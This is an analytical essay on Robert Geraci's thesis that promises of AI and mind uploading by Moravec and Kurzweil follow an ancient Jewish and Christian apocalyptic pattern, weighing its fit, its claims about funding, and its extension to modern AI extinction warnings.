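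Geraci did not think these authors were being cynical, though the claim that they "use" religious themes may suggest a calculated strategy. He credited them with "intellectual honesty" in how they presented their spiritual claims. They may simply have wanted what religious people want and expected to get it from machines.

### Robots with a religion of their own

In *Religion for the Robots*, a short column for the University of Chicago's *Sightings*, Geraci (2007) argued that intelligence alone would not give robots legal or ethical standing. People would have to see them as persons, which he thought would happen only if some robots practiced a religion they had freely chosen.

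Geraci's argument relied on Émile Durkheim, who held that religion helps to constitute social relationships, and Bruce Lincoln, who showed that religious language can unite people into groups or divide them. Geraci inferred that people would deny robots equal status if none could enter their religious lives. He did not require every robot to believe, since many humans do not. But he doubted that people would see atheism as a choice if all robots were atheists, and he considered the ability to make such choices necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for entry into human society.

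Geraci described asking his students the question. One objected that a robot could not attend his church because it would have no soul, and Geraci asked how he knew. He reminded the class that conquerors had often denied that other people had souls or real religion, and had used this to excuse barbarous behavior. He admitted that the comparison was unfair, but some students changed their minds and agreed that their gods could give a robot a soul if they wished.

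The argument is plausible as a prediction about what people would accept, at least in a religious society, but it is weaker as a standard for who is a person. It would make a robot atheist's personhood depend on whether other robots were religious, and nobody thinks a human atheist's personhood depends on other people's religion. Robots might also lack religion for reasons unrelated to intelligence or freedom. Dorobantu points out in *Could Robots Become Religious?* that naturalistic theories trace human religion to human bodies, needs and evolutionary history. A conscious robot with a different body and needs might never become interested in religion.

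In 2007 Geraci mainly asked how robots could gain equal status in society. In 2024 he argued more broadly that religion would also be central to recognizing whether a machine had reached human-level intelligence. He expected a robot that thought and felt as people do to need similar ways of finding meaning and to ask to join religious communities. He still did not count programmed behavior. Mindar, a robot at a temple in Kyoto, says it is closer to Buddhahood than a human because it has no attachments, but its programmers gave it those words.

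The 2024 article also develops the comparison that Geraci had offered his students. He drew on David Chidester's history of the Khoikhoi in southern Africa. European colonizers recognized that the Khoikhoi had a religion during times of relative peace, but called them savages and denied that they had one when they wanted Khoikhoi land or other resources. Geraci concluded that people should be wary of dismissing a robot's religion out of self-interest.

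But this history is also a reason to distrust religion as a test. The colonizers changed their verdict when it suited them, and the owners of valuable robots would have a similar motive to dismiss a machine's prayers as mere programming. Geraci acknowledged that even the study of robot religions could become "a new practice of domination", but he expected people to recognize robots as equals only if the robots showed an interest in religion.

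## 2008: the full argument that AI promises follow an apocalyptic pattern

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci turned from fictional machines to the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil. He identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated within the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to be transformed so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in Moravec's and Kurzweil's robotics books, which he thought gave these ideas the authority of science.

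### The ancient pattern and its modern counterpart

Geraci's ancient sources include 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch are Jewish works from the decades after Rome destroyed the Jerusalem Temple in 70 CE. Their authors wanted to know why God let his people suffer while their conquerors prospered. In 4 Ezra, Ezra complains to an angel that it would be better not to exist than to suffer without understanding why. The angel replies that the present age is quickly coming to an end, and Ezra later learns that God has made two worlds.

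Paul told the Christians of Corinth that the next world requires new bodies. He wrote that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, because what decays cannot last forever. The dead would therefore rise in bodies that do not decay, and the living would be changed in an instant.

| Element | Ancient example | Counterpart in the robotics books |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Ezra cannot understand why God's people suffer | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die, which Moravec calls a "wanton loss of knowledge and function" |
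| A heavenly new world | In Revelation, God makes a new heaven and earth without death or pain | Minds live in cyberspace and spread until the universe "wakes up" |
| Purified bodies | Paul expects imperishable bodies | Uploaded minds live in robots and later in virtual bodies |

The resemblance extends to the resurrection of the dead. In 2 Baruch, the earth first gives back the dead exactly as they were, so that the living can recognize them, and the righteous later take on the splendor of angels. In a 1978 essay quoted by Prisco (2010) in *Book Review*, Moravec suggested that a society of machines could store the information in human minds and genes, then reconstitute "a whole human community" if the occasion arose. By 1992 he thought that future minds would replay human history so many times that the present moment is almost certainly one of the replays.

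Geraci and Robinson add that Revelation and Moravec both describe history in two stages. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction, and then the New Jerusalem arrives. Moravec similarly expected robots to give people a comfortable life on Earth before machines replaced biological life. This similarity is more telling than the hope for a better world, which nearly every reformer shares. But Moravec also had a practical reason for the two stages, since robots could probably do people's jobs well before they could replace people altogether.

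### Where the match fails

The most obvious difference is that the robotics books have no God. In the ancient texts, the new world is certain because God has planned it. Moravec and Kurzweil rely instead on evolution, which they believe leads inevitably from biology to intelligent machines. Hugo de Garis, another author Geraci discussed, suggested that the rise of such machines might be built into the laws of physics. In an interview for *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), Geraci described the substitution as "slide out God and slide in … your pick of cosmic science laws".

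A law of this kind can make the future seem just as certain as a divine promise does, but unlike the promise, it can be tested. If computers stopped improving for thirty years, people would have reason to doubt Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns. A believer could explain a similar delay in a divine promise by concluding that God was waiting to fulfill it.

The robotics books also lack sin and judgment. Ancient writers hoped for new bodies partly because sin had tainted the old ones, and they expected God to punish the wicked and vindicate those who had suffered. Moravec complained about protein and slow neurons, which are physical limits rather than results of wrongdoing. His closest equivalent to the defeat of evil is a market prediction that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that companies would soon stop making it.

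Ezra wants justice, while Moravec wants a better memory and a longer life. This difference weakens the first row of the table. Geraci can call both complaints "alienation" only by leaving out what each man is complaining about.

The new bodies also differ. Paul compared the body that dies to a seed that grows into a far more glorious body, still continuous with the old one. In Moravec's operation, the old body dies and the mind goes on in a machine. Geraci's abstract, which calls the procedure downloading, attributes the immortality of these minds to their "infinite replicability", whereas no ancient apocalypse offers believers copies of themselves.

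The pattern is still real. Many political movements promise a new world to people who feel alienated from this one, but few say their followers will need different bodies to live in it, and even fewer promise to bring back the dead. But Geraci overstated the similarity when he wrote in his 2010 book that the modern promises are "almost identical" to the ancient ones.

### Is dualism part of the definition?

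The abstract of the 2008 article does not list dualism as one of the three elements, although Geraci had already defined apocalypticism, in a footnote to his 2007 article, as a dualist worldview that alienation makes worse and a transcendent world will resolve. His 2010 book and his 2019 summary with Robinson both made dualism the first of four elements. The summary pairs mind and body with software and hardware, and with machine and biology. Geraci had therefore changed how he counted the elements more than what he meant by apocalypticism.

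The count matters because Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits), objected that Geraci had overemphasized dualism in the 2010 book. Prisco liked the book very much and accepted that transhumanism is a religion. But in Prisco's account, transhumanists see differences of degree, regarding the body as a good machine and thinking that engineers can build better ones.

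If apocalypticism requires a sharp division between good minds and bad bodies, Prisco isn't apocalyptic, even though he looks forward to what the review itself calls "Moravec's apocalyptic vision". The three elements in the abstract fit him better, though he likes his body and so isn't very alienated from it. Geraci could reply that anyone who expects to leave the body behind already treats mind and body as separable, as Moravec admitted. But someone can believe that the mind can be separated from the body without believing that the body is bad.

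Kevin Warwick, who expected people to become cyborgs and keep their bodies, is harder to classify. Geraci includes him among Apocalyptic AI's supporting authors but notes that he disagreed about uploading. Warwick shared the frustration with the limits of biological thinking. But a brain with a computer attached still ages and dies with the rest of the body, so his cyborgs lack the immortality that makes uploading resemble resurrection. If they counted as having purified bodies, the third element of the pattern would cover almost any medical implant. Warwick seems to fit only part of the pattern, which is roughly how Geraci treats him.

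### Did the robotics books inherit the pattern?

Geraci and Robinson write that Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas "borrow their structure" from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, which is a stronger claim than saying they resemble it. Geraci had conceded in 2010 that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity, but he thought one could see in hindsight how the desire for it arose from apocalyptic traditions.

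To show this, a historian would need to trace how the ideas passed from the ancient texts to the robotics books. Noble's history of Christian hopes for technology covers much of this in general terms. Science fiction may account for some of the rest, since Moravec's 1978 essay appeared in the science fiction magazine *Analog*, and Prisco credits Arthur C. Clarke with describing mind uploading in a 1956 novel.

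Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* discusses a more openly Christian predecessor, the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. While serving as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, Teilhard came to believe that intelligence would survive the death of planets by escaping human flesh. He later argued that technological civilization was building a kind of planetary brain. Teilhard thus reached conclusions strikingly similar to Moravec's Mind Fire from Christian premises, though the similarity doesn't show that Moravec got his ideas from him.

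An essay in The Immanent Frame, an online publication about religion and secularism, traces belief in the Singularity to another possible source, the Californian counterculture and its spiritual experiments. That explanation fits Moravec, who was a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, better than Kurzweil, who made his career in Massachusetts. The wish to escape death needs no particular source, since Chinese emperors were seeking elixirs of immortality before anyone wrote Revelation. If the robotics books inherited anything from Christianity, it is most likely the more distinctive idea that all of history is heading for a single turning point, which will arrive soon.

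Moynihan describes an older dispute about the same problem. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is Christian hope for the end of history in secular form, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, which grew out of people's experience of accumulating knowledge and inventions. But Christianity, he argued, had taught people to expect an answer to the question of where history is going. When the Christian answer failed to arrive, they looked for one in the idea of progress, which could not support it.

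Blumenberg's account fits Moravec and Kurzweil rather well. Their material, such as the falling cost of computation, is modern and does not come from scripture, but they use it to answer questions about death and the destiny of the universe that price trends cannot settle. This is a weaker kind of inheritance than borrowing, and it explains why atheists might write this way without having read 4 Ezra.

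A comparison across religions would be a better test. If engineers from Hindu or Buddhist families, with little exposure to Christian culture, had independently come up with the same story, the case for descent would be weaker. Geraci admitted in 2010 that scholars had "no idea" how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there.

### Effects on culture and funding

Geraci's third claim is that these promises affect public life. He presented most of his evidence in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, and some of it is impressive. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of nanotechnology funding, telling members that humans are "not staying with the limitations of biology". A 2007 report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the Singularity. Kurzweil later helped found Singularity University, which received money from Google and was based on a NASA campus. More than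 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate program.

Geraci also reported contrary evidence. He wrote that Western robotics research "does not and cannot depend upon" the religious promises, which are of little use to someone building a firefighting robot. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

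The evidence shows that Kurzweil was influential, but much less clearly that the religious part of his message was the reason. Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with leading Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. But members of Congress had ordinary reasons to vote for that money, including jobs and competition with other countries, and might have done so even if Kurzweil had never mentioned escaping biology.

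The best evidence concerns William Sims Bainbridge, a program director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research. Bainbridge helped edit the published volumes of government-sponsored conferences on using technology to enhance human abilities. He also helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that aimed to make mind uploading possible, and argued that only "a transcendent, impractical, radical religion" could take humanity to the stars. Bainbridge had influence over research and openly held the beliefs Geraci describes. Showing that these beliefs changed what the foundation funded would require comparing grants made by officials who held them with grants made by officials who did not.

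### Does the resemblance make the forecasts less credible?

Kurzweil had replied to the religious reading of the Singularity before Geraci published his. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he acknowledged the apparent similarities between the Singularity and religious hopes, but said he had not been looking for a substitute faith. He had begun studying technology trends to time his inventions. The strongest version of this reply is that a forecast about computers is right or wrong because of what happens to computers, regardless of Kurzweil's motives or the forecast's resemblance to Revelation.

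This is correct, and Geraci never denied it, since he thought the promises deserved study even if they were implausible. His explanation of why the forecast appealed to people could be right even if Kurzweil was also right to defend it as true.

The resemblance can still be a reason to look harder at the evidence. People tend to be lenient with arguments for what they badly want, and few desires are stronger than the desire not to die. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who attributes such beliefs to "20th-century atheists" whose lives lacked the meaning that religion provides. Even if Torres is right about their psychology, their predictions could still be accurate.

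The evidence now supports some parts of the promise more than others. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity. Most contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but almost all thought this was centuries away. By late 2026 AI had advanced so quickly that this estimate looked far too long, but nobody had uploaded a human mind. The physicist Max Tegmark, who takes the dangers of advanced AI very seriously, told Fauria that the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is "in no way stronger" than the case for a religious afterlife.

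Success in one part of the forecast therefore lends little support to the other. A machine can become more intelligent than people without anyone learning to scan a living brain in enough detail to copy it, or settling whether the copy would be the same person. Personal immortality is the part of the forecast that most resembles religion, and it also has the least evidence.

### From promises of salvation to fears of extinction

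Recent writers have extended the apocalyptic reading to warnings that AI could kill everyone. But in 2007 Geraci had criticized the literary scholar Patrick Brantlinger for calling technology's darker possibilities "apocalyptic", because an apocalypse in Geraci's sense ends with a better world.

Thelot (2026) cites the 2008 article in *The AI Apocalypse* and describes a six-stage pattern: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuers are the researchers who work out how to give a superintelligent machine human values. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

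That conclusion does not follow, because warnings about nuclear war fit most of the same stages and the missiles are real. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who calculates the date from scripture. Warnings about AI rest on arguments about how machines behave, which may be mistaken but need a separate answer. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that people can separate the danger from the religious stories told about it.

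*Prophetic memory*, by Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), compares today's AI leaders and critics with the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. They discuss the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned that everyone will die if AI development continues on its present course. They note that Geraci's definition concerned estrangement and rebirth, whereas the current mood is one of doom.

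Some of their parallels are too easy to find. They count Altman's remark that "we'll see" better language models in the coming years as an echo of the prophets, because the Bible calls prophets seers. They also count Harari's denial that he is a prophet, because the prophet Amos denied it too. If both predicting and denying that one is a prophet count as evidence, the comparison seems to fit almost anyone.

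But Lagerkvist and colleagues do identify a better model for the warnings than the apocalypse, namely biblical prophecy. Prophets often predicted disaster hoping that people would change course and avoid it. When Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the city repents and God spares it. Yudkowsky and Hinton likewise want their predictions to fail. In 4 Ezra, by contrast, the end will come on schedule whatever anyone does, and Moravec and Kurzweil, in their own way, also thought the future they predicted was inevitable.

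Moynihan gives the clearest reason to distinguish extinction from apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by righting wrongs and rewarding the faithful, whereas extinction would end that order because the universe would carry on with nobody left to care about right and wrong. Moynihan thinks religious habits can still distort the debate, for example when people expect a well-behaved superintelligence to bring history to a perfect end, but he insists that this does not make the risk unreal.

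Geraci's argument about salvation therefore applies fairly well to people who expect AI to bring either extinction or paradise, since their paradise often includes the old promises of abundance and endless life. But it applies poorly to a warning of extinction alone, which promises no new world or new bodies. There is also less reason to suspect wishful thinking in such a warning, because very few people wish for human extinction.

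Other motives are possible. Religion News Service observes that some believers find talk of the end times reassuring because it puts them on the side of the power that can destroy the world, and suggests that doom-laden talk from AI's supporters is similar. Geraci pointed to money, telling Fauria that there is now "a financial incentive" for Altman to say that human-level AI is close. Money may explain some of what company leaders say, but it does little to explain Hinton, who began warning the public after leaving his job at Google.

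Lagerkvist and colleagues end by recalling that one biblical test of a prophet was whether the predictions came true. That test works well enough for Kurzweil's dates, but by the time a warning of extinction came true, it would be too late to act, so people have to judge the reasons for the warning in advance.
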